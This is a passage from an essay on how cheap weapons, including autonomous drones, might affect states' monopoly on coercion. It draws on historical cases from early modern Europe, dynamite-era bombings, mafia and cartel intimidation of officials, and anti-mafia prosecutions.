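Orwell expected exceptions, and he thought a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". The bigger difficulty for his argument is that guns got cheaper for centuries while European kings got stronger. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, gathered the surviving prices from England, France and Germany. His working paper *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?* dates the fall in the relative price of artillery,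 handguns and gunpowder to between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries.

Village blacksmiths could easily make matchlocks, the most common muskets until the mid-seventeenth century. But in the 1690s, French entrepreneurs such as Maximilien Titon supplied about 600,000 flintlocks, which they bought from small workshops. Although anyone could own a musket, only a king could buy that many and pay men to carry them for years. Hoffman notes that he measured the price of weapons, not the cost of being effective in war, which also depends on training, supplies and the ability to raise money. Like the gang in the invented price table, a king had to pay for more than weapons.

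### Cannon and the size of states

Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, tried to explain why large states replaced small ones in Europe. As Tilly summarises him, Bean thought that large armies produce force more efficiently than small ones until they become too hard to command. Cannon improved in the fifteenth century and could break small medieval forts, so a lord with one castle could no longer hold out against a king with siege artillery. This made larger, permanent armies and central governments worthwhile.

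Tilly objected to Bean's dates. He wrote that armies began attacking fortified cities with cannon and infantry together only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that by then engineers had developed the *trace italienne*, a low, angled fortress designed to resist cannon. Naval warfare was also becoming more decisive, which helped small seafaring powers such as the Dutch Republic. But *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* argues that gunpowder had overturned defenders' long-standing advantage in sieges by the end of that war in 1453. That would support Bean's timing, though the new fortresses could still have cancelled the effect. Tilly conceded that these fortresses were expensive, which favoured states with more tax revenue.

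Handguns may have mattered as much as cannon. *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* (1993) argues that ancient and medieval armies did not fight more efficiently as they grew, because only the front ranks could fight. Once every soldier could fire on every enemy, an army's strength grew with the square of its numbers. Suppose an army of 1,000 fights two equally skilled armies of 500, one after the other. If only the front ranks can fight, the large army has 500 men left after the first battle, and the second is a draw. If everyone can fire at everyone, the winner of each battle has √(A² − B²) men left, where A and B are the sizes of the larger and smaller armies. The large army then has 866 men left after the first battle and 707 after the second.

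Small lords could therefore own good muskets and still lose to a bigger army with the same muskets. A larger force might have the same advantage with drones that return and strike again. Drones that explode on their targets can't fight the next enemy, so having more of them would help less.

### The bill for war

Tilly emphasized the cost of fighting more than any one weapon. A lord at war needed men, arms, food and lodging, and he took them from the people he controlled. Taking them year after year required tax collectors, account keepers and courts, and it was easier once he had got rid of local rivals who wanted the same goods. The larger administration then let him fight larger wars. Tilly thought rulers built states without planning to, as they tried to beat their competitors.

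In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris, at 12.5 percent, to fight the emperor Charles V. The crown's debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion, some eighteen years of royal revenue, when Louis XIV died in 1715. Wars also raised taxes, which seldom fell all the way back. *War and the State in Africa* (Herbst, 1990) cites a study of English state revenue between 1688 and 1815 that found six major jumps, each at the start of a war.

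Tilly wrote that where ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers had to concede rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, and that those concessions limited what later rulers could do.

But wars were already frequent before strong states appeared. *State Capacity* (2015) attributes the later rise of strong states to the growing importance of money in winning wars. When money matters little, the threat of war discourages rulers from building an administration, since an enemy may seize the revenue. When money decides wars, rulers who can tax survive. If so, cheap weapons might threaten states in a way Orwell didn't mention, by reducing the military advantage of collecting taxes well.

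Historians still dispute how much war shaped Europe's map. Tilly estimated that the number of European states fell from some 200 in 1500 to about 25 by 1918. Scott Abramson found that the average size of states fell between 1100 and 1790 and that larger states were more likely to disappear, which seems to contradict the theory that war favored large states. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) replied that Abramson hadn't connected the borders to actual wars. It did so for 1490 to 1790 and found that the great powers gained much of their territory by fighting, but it found little sign of a ruthless contest in which conquerors simply absorbed all other states. Other scholars point to royal marriages and inheritance, and *Tilly Goes to Church* argues that medieval popes deliberately kept Europe divided by funding proxy wars and forming alliances.

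### How kings disarmed their rivals

Kings relied on armed lords to raise troops, and the lords could turn those troops against them. Tilly notes that before the seventeenth century, a child on the throne reliably led to civil war.

The Tudors, who ruled England from 1485 to 1603, tried to reduce this danger in four ways. They broke up the great lords' bands of armed retainers, tore down their fortresses, discouraged them from settling quarrels by violence, and worked to stop tenants and dependants from following the lords into a fight. None of these measures relied on making weapons scarce. The Crown was more cautious on the Scottish border, where the Percy and Dacre families' armies and castles threatened the king but also defended him against Scottish invaders. These families eventually submitted too.

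This happened later in France. In his *Political Testament*, Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII from 1624, recalled that when he took office the nobles behaved as if they weren't the king's subjects. He had good reason to exaggerate the disorder he inherited, but the king's armies were in fact fighting rebel lords, both Protestant and Catholic, and pulling down their castles. The king also condemned duelling, private armies and the carrying of lethal weapons.

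A royal order of 1626, translated in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Edict of 1626 ordering the demolition of the feudal castles in France* (1906), extended the demolitions to every stronghold in the interior that was not needed to defend the frontier. The king complained that these places cost him money for "useless garrisons" and sheltered people who disturbed the provinces. He also said that assemblies of his subjects, including one in Brittany in 1614, had repeatedly asked for the demolitions. This claim may partly have been a political excuse, but people who lived near a castle had good reason to want it gone.

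Despite the order, great nobles raised armies again during the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653. Richelieu's principle took about half a century to become reality. Meanwhile, the monarchy bought off many nobles with tax exemptions, honorary offices and pensions, so their comfort came to depend on the king's survival.

*Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State* (Cappelen and Hariri, 2022) measures the state's monopoly on coercion by the share of castles the Crown controlled. The measure agrees well with historians' accounts of England, Denmark and Sweden. But it treats every private castle as a loss for the king, which *Castles* (Desierto and Koyama, 2026) considers a mistake for the Middle Ages.

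Desierto and Koyama model a king who rules through barons and can't bind himself to keep his promises to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baron's land and men add 100 to the king's strength, and that his castle would let him take back 40 of it if he rebelled. If the king could gain only 30 by breaking his word, he would keep it. If the castle protected only 10, the king would break his word, and a baron who expected this would rather fight than join him. In the model, private castles therefore bring more barons into the kingdom and keep them there. In France, at least, barons also had a duty to hand over their castles when their overlord needed them.

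The model can't explain all the civil wars, and only the king breaks promises in it. But it shows why private armed force doesn't always mean that a ruler is failing. A king could tolerate armed barons whose interests he could manage, much as some Latin American states tolerate gangs that keep order. He had more to fear from weapons held by people with whom he had no bargain.

### Why Africa's states took another path

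Herbst asked what happens to states that don't have to fight for survival. African countries became independent with borders that Europeans had drawn, and in 1963 their leaders agreed to keep them. In 1990, Herbst found no border that had changed against a state's will since independence. When Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979, for example, it overthrew Idi Amin but annexed nothing. Weak states survived, whereas in Europe in 1600 their neighbours would have conquered them.

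Herbst thought peace helped keep African states weak. Their governments found it hard to tax incomes and land, so they taxed goods at the border, which took only a few officials. Tariffs supplied 20.5 percent of the average African state's revenue, against 1.3 percent in industrial countries. People had no common enemy to unite them either. Herbst accepts that poverty and large farming populations also kept taxes low, but he argues that they can't account for the whole problem.

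In this account, internal enemies strengthen a state less than foreign ones do. Armed groups inside a country may force its government to raise more money, but they rarely threaten the state's existence, and they divide the people who would have to pay. If that is right, a state attacked by gangs with drones might not become stronger by fighting them. It could also stay weak for decades, because no neighbour will take it over. Neighbouring armies entered Congo in the late 1990s, but its borders did not change, and armed groups were still taxing its villages years later.

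Tilly also noticed that many newer states got their weapons from foreign patrons, so their armies never had to bargain with people at home for the money to buy them. Those armies came to overshadow every other institution. The same reasoning applies to a cartel that buys drones with cocaine money. It needs nothing from the village it bombs, so it has no reason to offer the village anything.

### Dynamite

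Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. It is the closest parallel to a cheap autonomous weapon, since one person could hide it under a coat, leave it in a building and be gone before it exploded. Newspapers and politicians at the time were as alarmed by it as writers on drones are by drones now.

Between 1881 and 1885, Irish republicans known as Fenians, with money and organisers from the United States, bombed Britain to force it out of Ireland. They attacked a barracks in Salford, government offices in London, railway stations and the Underground. In 1884 they wrecked part of Scotland Yard, including the offices of the detectives who were looking for them. On one day in January 1885 they hit the Tower of London, Westminster Hall and the chamber of the House of Commons. They killed few people, and three bombers died in their own explosion at London Bridge.

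In 1883, Parliament rushed through the Explosive Substances Act, which required anyone found with explosives in suspicious circumstances to show a lawful reason for having them. In the same year the Metropolitan Police set up the Special Irish Branch, which grew into Britain's political police. Informers had infiltrated the Fenian groups in America, and courts gave several bombers life sentences. The bombing campaign ended in 1885. Irish members of Parliament, who held the balance of power after that year's election, did far more than the bombers to put Irish self-government on the agenda.

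In March 1881 the Russian revolutionary group People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with home-made bombs, having already blown up part of the Winter Palace. Its leaders then tried to coerce his son, Alexander III. They wrote to him and offered to stop the attacks if he granted an amnesty and an elected assembly. He knew who they were, what they wanted and what they could do, but he refused. He dropped his father's plan for a modest reform and brought in emergency powers, and within a few years the police had destroyed the group with the help of an informer.

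Anarchists frightened governments most. They killed President Sadi Carnot of France in 1894, the Spanish prime minister Antonio Cánovas in 1897, Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, King Umberto I of Italy in 1900 and President William McKinley in 1901. All five killers used a blade or a pistol. Dynamite made it much easier to bomb a café or a theatre, but a determined person could already kill a head of state without it, and a successor soon took office. France restricted the anarchist press in 1893 and 1894, and in 1898 governments met in Rome to coordinate their policing of anarchists.

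Dynamite attacks led to more police in Europe but produced no private rulers. The lack of private rulers is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any of the bombers wanted to become one. The Fenians and People's Will wanted a different state, and the anarchists wanted no state at all.

Extortionists are a better test. From about 1903, criminals in New York and other American cities sent letters to Italian immigrants demanding money, often signed with a black hand, and some of them dynamited the shops of people who refused. Many shopkeepers paid. But the "Black Hand" was a label that any gang or lone criminal could use, not an organisation, so victims were like the hardware shop owner when she can't tell real threats from impostors. Paying one letter-writer did not stop the next. The extortion lasted well over a decade without turning into anything like government, and it faded around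 the time Prohibition offered criminals better money. Dynamite was plentiful throughout, but the letter-writers did not control the streets.

### When cheap guns did help

Cheap firearms have helped people defeat strong states. Orwell's examples include the Abyssinians (Ethiopians), who used modern rifles to destroy an Italian force at Adwa in 1896. He also cites the Boers of southern Africa, who beat Britain in 1881, then held out for more than two years against a much larger British army before losing in 1902. After 1945, guerrillas with light weapons outlasted France in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although Orwell thought every military development since the rifle had favoured the state.

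Most of these fighters had more than rifles. Ethiopia was an empire with a tax system, and the Boers had two republics. The American colonists had assemblies that could raise money and issue orders. The Vietnamese and Afghan guerrillas received weapons and supplies from foreign governments, and the Algerians had support across the border in Tunisia and Morocco. Cheap guns let organised people resist a stronger army, and those who won generally took over a state or founded one. Their success is evidence that a state can lose control, but it is much weaker evidence that private groups can do without a state.

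The armed groups in Congo are the best modern examples of private rule with cheap guns, but even there the NDC-R relied on its census and tax collectors as well as its guns.

### The private force that states gave up

States didn't always want a monopoly on coercion. Tilly notes that in wartime they commissioned privateers (private ships licensed to rob enemy merchants) and hired former bandits to raid their enemies. When the wars ended, many crews became pirates and many soldiers became bandits.

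In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson traced how states stopped relying on foreign soldiers and private forces. Eighteenth-century rulers filled their armies with foreigners, who at times made up more than half of the Prussian army. Trading companies also fought their own wars, and in the early nineteenth century the English East India Company had a larger army than Britain did. Governments gained sailors, soldiers and colonies this way without paying their full cost.

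Thomson argues that rulers stopped relying on private forces because of consequences they hadn't intended. Privateers became pirates and attacked neutral ships. Trading companies started wars that their governments had to finish. A government could hardly call itself neutral while its own subjects fought for one side, and in 1794 the United States made it a crime to enlist for a foreign power on American soil. Other countries later passed similar laws. In 1856 Britain, France and several other powers abolished privateering in the Declaration of Paris. The United States refused to sign because its small navy relied on private ships in wartime.

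No new weapon explains why private war at sea largely died out. Merchants could still arm their ships in 1857, but governments had stopped licensing them and had agreed to treat the practice as illegitimate. The monopoly on coercion is partly an agreement among states, so states can also weaken it on purpose, for instance by arming drone crews they can later disown.

### What has a precedent

Most of what alarms people about autonomous weapons has happened before in some form.

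| Feature | Closest precedent | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| One person can do great damage | Dynamite | Little |
| Parts come from ordinary trade | Muskets from village smiths, dynamite from mines | Little |
| The attacker escapes before the harm | A bomb on a timer | The attacker need never visit the place |
| The weapon finds one particular person | A hired gunman | Nobody has to follow or recognise the victim |
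| Force doesn't depend on popular support | Foreign mercenaries | The force can't desert or demand its back pay |

The comparison with dynamite is weakest in the last two rows. A bomber had to carry the bomb, and police could catch him on the way or persuade one of his friends to inform on him. Bombs were also a poor way to kill a particular person, which may be why the anarchists who killed heads of state preferred pistols and knives. A weapon that could target a single judge or shopkeeper, again and again, would be better suited to coercion than dynamite was.

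Orwell's assumption that cheap weapons are democratic fits autonomous weapons poorly. It made sense for muskets and rifles because each needed a person willing to carry it. A king who wanted 100,000 muskets in the field had to find 100,000 men, and a rebel leader had to persuade people to join. Because these people could refuse, they could ask for something in return. Autonomous weapons could be as cheap as rifles and still need very few willing people, so a rich man without followers could use them as easily as a popular movement could. Mercenaries gave rulers some of the same freedom, but they mutinied when they weren't paid, which rulers had to take into account.

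## Threats against officials

A rich man without followers would struggle to govern a town, but he might not need to if he could frighten the officials who already do. The courts and tax offices would stay open, and a few of the officials would quietly do what he wanted. He wouldn't have to learn what every shopkeeper earns, settle quarrels or keep rival gangs away. Such threats can weaken a state's monopoly on coercion without replacing the state with a private ruler.

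### Silver or lead

Colombian judges and officials who worked against the drug trade often received a message in their first week: *plata o plomo*, silver or lead. They could take a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, turned this offer into a model. An official earns a wage w and controls something a group wants, such as a contract or a verdict. Doing the favour would cost him c, which covers his conscience and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b if he agrees and threatens a punishment p if he refuses. He agrees if:

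w + b − c ≥ w − p, which means b ≥ c − p

Each increase in the threat therefore reduces the bribe the group must pay by the same amount. But some officials refuse because they are incorruptible or too closely watched, and the model assumes that the group punishes everyone who refuses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official earns 200, the favour would cost him 100, and half of all officials refuse whatever the group offers. To persuade the others, the bribe and the threatened punishment must together be worth 100. Suppose also that a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x²/100, since larger ones are harder to deliver. A small bribe, such as a job for the official's cousin, can cost the group less than it is worth to him. The group's expected cost is lowest with a bribe of 50 and a threat of 50. If new weapons cut the cost of punishment to a quarter, x²/400, the cheapest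 combination is a bribe of 20 and a threat of 80.

| | Threat | Bribe | Smallest favour worth pursuing | What the job is worth to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Bribes and threats | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Threats at a quarter of the cost | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

When threats are cheap, an official ends up with 120 whether he agrees (200 + 20 − 100) or refuses (200 − 80), so anyone who can earn more than that elsewhere stays out of public office. A gang that wants a contract worth 30 would leave the official alone in the second row but go after him in the third. Cheaper weapons therefore lead to more corruption and less able officials, even though the bribes get smaller.

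A government could raise salaries to make up the difference. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminals then used more violence against them. The improvement came from politicians changing their behaviour in office, not from better people entering politics. Under the model, another remedy is to give each official less to decide, since nobody would threaten the official in the third row over a contract worth 10.

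Real threats can make officials resign with very little killing. In June 2002 the FARC, then Colombia's main guerrilla group, told 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors to resign. Within two months 222 of them had done so, and the FARC had killed two mayors. But the mayors knew who was threatening them, and the FARC had thousands of fighters to back up its demand. A small group with a few drones would have found it harder to frighten that many mayors at once.

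### Before the vote or after it

Most of the careful research on violence against politicians comes from Italy. Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2018), in *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, compiled a list of 452 people, excluding mafiosi, whom the Sicilian Mafia murdered between 1945 and 2013. Murders of politicians, party activists and trade unionists were about two to three times as frequent in the twelve months before a national election as in other months, while murders of entrepreneurs, police officers and judges showed no clear change.

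The same study found that total homicides rose by 16 percent before elections in Sicily, Calabria and Campania, compared with other regions. This is harder to interpret because the rise would mean dozens of extra deaths a year in Sicily alone, while the list of victims includes about one extra political murder. Most of the additional killings must therefore have been unrelated to politics.

The murders seem to have changed votes. The Mafia traditionally opposed the Left, and one more political murder in a town before an election reduced the Left's share of the vote there by about 2.4 percentage points. The murders also affected politicians who survived. Alesina and colleagues counted how often members of parliament from Sicily mentioned the Mafia in 8,833 speeches between 1948 and 2008. They estimated that members mentioned it more than twice as often as usual in the two weeks after a murder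 with no political victim, but hardly more than usual after a political murder.

Some evidence suggests that threats drive able people away from politics. Alesina and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that politicians in areas under criminal control tend to have poorer earning prospects outside politics. But they found that violence before elections made no difference to the education of the people elected to parliament, and very little to their age or experience.

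Daniele and Dipoppa (2016), in *Mafia, Elections and Violence against Politicians*, studied 1,111 attacks on Italian local politicians and officials from 2010 to 2014, excluding 2012, which an Italian charity had compiled from news reports and victims. Only two were murders, and about two thirds were threatening letters or arson, mostly against cars and town halls. Because Italian towns vote at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of an election from the effect of the season. In Sicily, Calabria and Campania, the chance of an attack rose by 9 percentage points in the first 30 days after a local election, and the increase came from towns that had just changed their government. Regions with little organised crime showed no such rise.

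The 9 points apply only to towns that had at least one attack, so the figure for an ordinary town would be much lower. Police rarely solve these cases, but the regional pattern suggests that the mafias were behind most of the rise.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Alesina and colleagues point out that everyone knows where the national parties stand, so the Mafia can try to change the result of a national election before the vote. Most local politicians belong to small local lists whose attitude to organised crime is unknown until they take office, and a new mayor makes important appointments within weeks. On this reading, the mafias threaten new mayors when a warning can influence the most decisions.

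Il Sole 24 Ore reports 328 acts of intimidation against Italian local officials in 2024, up from 315 in 2023, after five years of decline.

### Mexican mayors and candidates

Criminals in Mexico kill far more politicians. Between 2007 and 2012, cartels murdered 64 mayors, 45 other municipal officials and seven candidates. Trejo and Ley (2019), in *High-Profile Criminal Violence*, found this surprising because criminals usually prefer bribes, which attract less attention. Using their own data on the attacks, they argue that wars between cartels explain only part of the violence. Cartels concentrated their attacks on local authorities whose political rivals controlled the federal government and left them unprotected. They attacked more often around local elections and moved from one municipality to the next to build larger territories.

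Trejo and Ley conclude that the cartels were trying to capture local governments and set up their own rule. If so, frightening officials can help a cartel establish a private coercive order, as well as serve as an alternative to one. A cartel that controls the mayor can use the town's police and budget, so it needs to build much less for itself.

Mexico News Daily's *How Mexican cartels wield electoral violence* counted more than 30 candidates and would-be candidates murdered before Mexico's June 2024 elections. That October, killers beheaded Alejandro Arcos, the mayor of Chilpancingo, less than a week after he took office. The timing fits the Italian pattern of attacks on new mayors.

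Some attacks have backfired. In November 2025 a gunman at a public Day of the Dead celebration killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, who had campaigned loudly against the cartels. Thousands of people protested, his widow took over as mayor, and the federal government sent more troops to the state of Michoacán. In 2020 dozens of gunmen ambushed Omar García Harfuch, Mexico City's police chief. He survived, blamed the Jalisco cartel, and in 2024 became the federal security secretary.

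### Drones aimed at leaders

In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. They injured several soldiers but not Maduro. A little-known group claimed the attack on social media. The government arrested dozens of people, including an opposition member of parliament, whom a court later sentenced to eight years in prison. The attack gave Maduro a reason to lock up his opponents, and he stayed in power until American forces captured him in 2026.

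In November 2021 a drone hit the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, after guards had shot down two others. The attack injured several guards, but Kadhimi escaped serious harm. Suspicion fell on Iran-aligned militias, whose political allies had just done badly in an election, but no group claimed the attack. Kadhimi stayed in office for almost another year.

In the Belgian case, police arrested three young men before any attack took place. Belga's *Three young men arrested in Antwerp over alleged terror plot targeting politicians* reports that police searched four homes in October 2025 and found what looked like a home-made bomb. Prosecutors suspect the men of jihadist motives and think they planned to attach explosives to a drone. The foreign minister named the prime minister, Bart De Wever, as a target. The Brussels Times' *Foiled terror attack on politicians was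 technically impossible, say suspects' lawyers* reports that defence lawyers called the attack "technically impossible". Aktualności.BE's *Proces młodych dżihadystów w Antwerpii* (2026) reports that the trial of two suspects was due to open in Antwerp on 8 December 2026. So far the main result has been the foreign minister's promise of stronger defences, made in a post quoted by The National (2025).

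The latest reported plot involves a state. In November 2026, Israel warned the United States that Iran might use drones to attack President Donald Trump and senior officials, according to UG Diplomat's *Israel Alerts US to Alleged Drone Plot Targeting Trump and Senior Officials* (2026). 24 Канал's *Моссад предупредил США о планах Ирана убить Трампа с помощью взрывных дронов* (2026) adds that the warning led the United States to break off talks with Iran. If so, the reported threat hardened the US position without an attack taking place. But Israel was at war with Iran that year and had its own reasons to pass on such a warning.

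None of these drones killed a leader, and no government is known to have given the attackers what they wanted. Four cases are too few to show that the method can't work. Successful coercion would also be much harder to notice, because a minister who gives in to a private threat has a strong reason to hide it.

### Palermo, 1992

On 23 May 1992 the Sicilian Mafia blew up a stretch of motorway near Palermo, killing the judge Giovanni Falcone, his wife and three police guards. Falcone had helped prepare the mass trial that sent hundreds of mafiosi to prison. On 19 July a car bomb killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino and five guards.

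The state did not back down, though the Mafia's boss, Totò Riina, may have expected it to. Crowds in Palermo protested against the Mafia and the politicians who had tolerated it. The government sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily, offered better terms to mafiosi who testified, and moved imprisoned bosses to a strict regime that cut them off from their men. Police caught Riina in January 1993. There was a precedent in 1982, when parliament made mafia membership a crime ten days after the Mafia murdered Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the general whom the government had sent to Palermo to fight it.

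The state's response was not always firm. In 1993, Mafia bombings in Florence, Rome and Milan killed ten people. That November, the justice minister let the strict prison regime lapse for more than 300 prisoners. Prosecutors later accused several officials of carrying the Mafia's threats to the government, but Italy's highest court confirmed their acquittal in 2023. Whatever the reason for the minister's decision, the bombings stopped, and the strict regime still exists.

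The Mafia seems to have concluded that the murders were a mistake. According to Alesina and colleagues, Riina had weakened an old rule against attacking state officials, and his successor, Bernardo Provenzano, was more restrained. Newsday describes clans in Puglia, in southern Italy, that also avoid spectacular violence so that the police and the public will forget about them while they launder drug money and steer public contracts. They haven't given up threats altogether, since one judge there was living under 24-hour police escort in 2024.

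### Who gives in

Officials can give in to threats most easily when nobody will notice. A mayor can award a contract to the firm a gang favors, and a judge can find a fault in the paperwork. Officials are also more likely to give in when nobody will defend them, as the mayors in Trejo and Ley's study found. If two rival gangs threaten a mayor with opposite demands, the mayor gains little by obeying either. Most of the Italian attacks met these conditions, since they were small, local and aimed at people with limited protection.

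Killing a famous person can unite against the killers people who otherwise disagree, and a government that yields must do so in public. Italy could act on public anger in 1992 because it had recent convictions, experienced prosecutors and mafiosi who were willing to talk. Mexico's government sent troops after Manzo's murder, but most killers there go free, so a cartel may expect the anger to pass.

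Dal Bó and colleagues' basic model leaves out this reaction because it treats the cost of punishing an official as fixed. Suppose the state responds so strongly to a notorious murder that punishment costs the group x²/25 instead of x²/400. The group's best threat then falls from 80 to 20, its best bribe rises from 20 to 80, and the smallest favour worth pursuing rises from 20 to 80. This leaves the group worse off than it was before it had cheap weapons, as shown in the second row of the table.

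National politicians never appear among the victims in Daniele and Dipoppa's data. The researchers suggest this is because national politicians have better protection and attacking them would provoke the state. Cheap autonomous weapons could overcome that protection, but an attack would still provoke the state, so these weapons might affect mayors, prosecutors and local judges more than presidents.

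### An attack without a signature

Anonymous threats work better against a judge than against a shopkeeper. A judge in the middle of a mafia trial can usually guess who sent the drone, and if she can't, the group can tell her privately. Impostors also matter less, because anyone who pretends to be the group and demands an acquittal is asking for what the group wants anyway.

Whether anonymity also prevents a backlash depends on how many suspects there are. The Mafia didn't claim the 1992 murders, but almost everyone believed it had committed them. If several gangs all had reason to kill a prosecutor, the public wouldn't know which one to be angry at. A government can also blame whoever it likes, as many Venezuelans thought Maduro's did in 2018.

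A gang could exploit this by killing a judge whom a rival had threatened, so that the soldiers go after the rival. The most notorious gang in a city would have the most to fear from this, and might even want to protect the judges from other people's drones.

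## How states have regained control

Threatening officials is dangerous for criminal groups partly because states sometimes retaliate forcefully. Since the 1980s the governments of Italy, the United States, Japan, El Salvador and Russia have each broken or weakened groups that had taxed and protected people for years. They imprisoned members, cut off income, gave customers alternatives, or hired the violent men themselves, and none relied mainly on making weapons scarce. Most of these methods work on people, so they may work less well against a group that has replaced its gunmen with machines.

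### Putting the organisation on trial

At three large trials in the late 1960s, Italian prosecutors charged hundreds of alleged mafiosi with dozens of crimes, and the courts convicted very few of them. Prosecutors had to connect each man to a particular crime, and hardly anyone inside the Mafia would help. Under the 1982 law against mafia membership, they no longer had to make that connection, but they still needed an insider's help. They got it from Tommaso Buscetta, a senior mafioso whose rivals had murdered two of his sons and a son-in-law. After Brazil extradited him to Italy in 1984, he told Giovanni Falcone how the Mafia's families were connected and who led them.

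Falcone belonged to a small group of Palermo magistrates who shared their files and signed orders together, so killing one of them would not stop a prosecution. In 1980 nearly all of the prosecutor Gaetano Costa's colleagues had refused to sign charges against 55 members of a heroin network. Costa signed them, and the Mafia killed him.

The mass trial opened in February 1986 in a bunker inside the walls of Palermo's prison, and the verdict came in December 1987. According to Time's *Italy Hitting Back*, the court sent 338 of the 452 defendants to jail, 19 of them for life, and acquitted the other 114. Many of the convicted men went free while they appealed, but Italy's highest court upheld the verdict in January 1992. The Mafia murdered Falcone less than four months later, and the crackdown that followed hurt the Mafia more than the trial had.

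Paoli (2008), in *The Decline of the Italian Mafia*, credits that crackdown with most of the decline of both Sicily's Cosa Nostra and the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of neighbouring Calabria. A 1991 law had offered witnesses protection and shorter sentences, and the two regions responded differently:

| | Sicily | Calabria |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the main mafia, mid-1990s | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Former criminals under state protection, late 1996 | about 420 | about 160 |
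| Organised-crime murders, 1991 | 253 | 165 |
| Organised-crime murders, 2003 | 10 | 26 |

Sicily had about one protected witness for every eight members of Cosa Nostra, and Calabria had about one for every 32 members of the 'Ndrangheta, though some witnesses came from smaller groups. The 'Ndrangheta relies more on blood ties, and people seldom inform on their relatives. Murders also fell more in Sicily, but two regions are too few to establish that the witnesses caused the difference.

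Murders are a doubtful measure because Bernardo Provenzano, who led Cosa Nostra after Riina, told his men to stop attracting attention. Paoli's other evidence is stronger. A national anti-mafia agency obtained 1,627 arrest warrants against members of Sicilian groups between 1992 and mid-2006, and says it seized assets worth over €1 billion from them. By the late 1990s many mafia families in Palermo had stopped paying the relatives of imprisoned members. The boss Matteo Messina Denaro wrote to Provenzano that if the police went on like this, "they will not only arrest all of us but even our chairs". Police caught Provenzano in 2006 and Messina Denaro in 2023.

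Provenzano had tried to protect Cosa Nostra from informers by cutting the number of full members, trusting only a few lieutenants and sending them typed notes by courier. The notes became evidence once police found them. Cosa Nostra also lost most of its role in the international drug trade, so it fell back on extortion and asked almost every local business for a payment small enough not to provoke people. Repression made the organisation poorer, but the shopkeepers it extorted may not have noticed that the state was regaining control.

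### How the American Mafia shrank

American prosecutors also found it hard to convict bosses who gave orders and left the violence to others. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970 made it a crime to run or take part in an "enterprise", such as a Mafia family, through a pattern of crimes, meaning at least two within ten years. *Busting the Mob* (Jacobs, Panarella and Worthington, 1994) explains that prosecutors could now try a whole family together and show the jury its history, its structure and all its rackets. Each RICO conviction carried up to 20 years in prison.

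Suppose a prosecutor wants to convict the boss of the gang that extorts money from the hardware shop. Under the older laws she would have tried him for one fire, but RICO lets her show that the gang exists and that he helped run it by ordering, say, an arson and an extortion years apart. Critics object that jurors who hear about dozens of crimes will assume every defendant is guilty of something.

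RICO had little effect for about ten years because prosecutors were slow to get used to it. From about 1980 they used it in almost every major Mafia case, together with wiretaps and a programme that gave witnesses new identities. Before then, only one member of the American Mafia, Joseph Valachi, had publicly broken its code of silence. In the 1980s and early 1990s senior members also broke it, including Salvatore Gravano, second in command of New York's Gambino family, who admitted to 19 killings. Courts convicted 23 bosses between 1981 and 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Godfathers in Mafia Get 100-Yr. Terms* reported that a judge sentenced the heads of three New York families to 100 years each in January 1987.

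Finckenauer's *La Cosa Nostra in the United States* estimated in about 2000 that the organization had 1,100 initiated members left, roughly 80 percent of them around New York. Some families were between a tenth and half the size they had been 30 years earlier, and others had disappeared.

Prosecution was only one cause of the American Mafia's decline. Reuter (1995), in *The decline of the American Mafia*, thought the Mafia's own conservatism had helped to ruin it. *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather* (Jacobs, 2020), a summary of later research, adds that Italian neighbourhoods shrank as their residents joined the mainstream, which left fewer recruits. Convictions removed senior members so quickly that families needed many replacements, just as young Italian Americans were finding better alternatives.

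### Cutting off the money

When a boss goes to prison, a new one can take over the business, so prosecutors also went after the businesses. In 1982 they used RICO's civil provisions against a New Jersey branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, which the Genovese family had dominated since the 1950s. A judge put a trustee in charge, with the power to remove corrupt officials and hold fair elections. Prosecutors brought similar cases against other unions, with mixed results. Jacobs and colleagues describe trustees who spent years in court against officials who refused to give up control.

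New York had clearer success with rubbish collection. For almost 50 years a Mafia cartel forced businesses to pay inflated prices, at a cost Finckenauer puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. The city set up a commission that investigated and licensed each company, required competitive bids and set maximum prices, and the cartel ended. The commission could refuse a company a licence because of who owned it, without needing a witness to a murder.

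Japan made ordinary businesses responsible for refusing to deal with the yakuza. A law that took effect in March 1992 lets prefectures designate violent groups without outlawing them. Police can then order members to stop certain acts, such as using the group's name to demand protection money. Local ordinances, which covered the whole country by October 2011, barred businesses from knowingly giving the yakuza money or other benefits. Banks, landlords and phone companies now include contract clauses that let them drop a customer who turns out to be a yakuza member.

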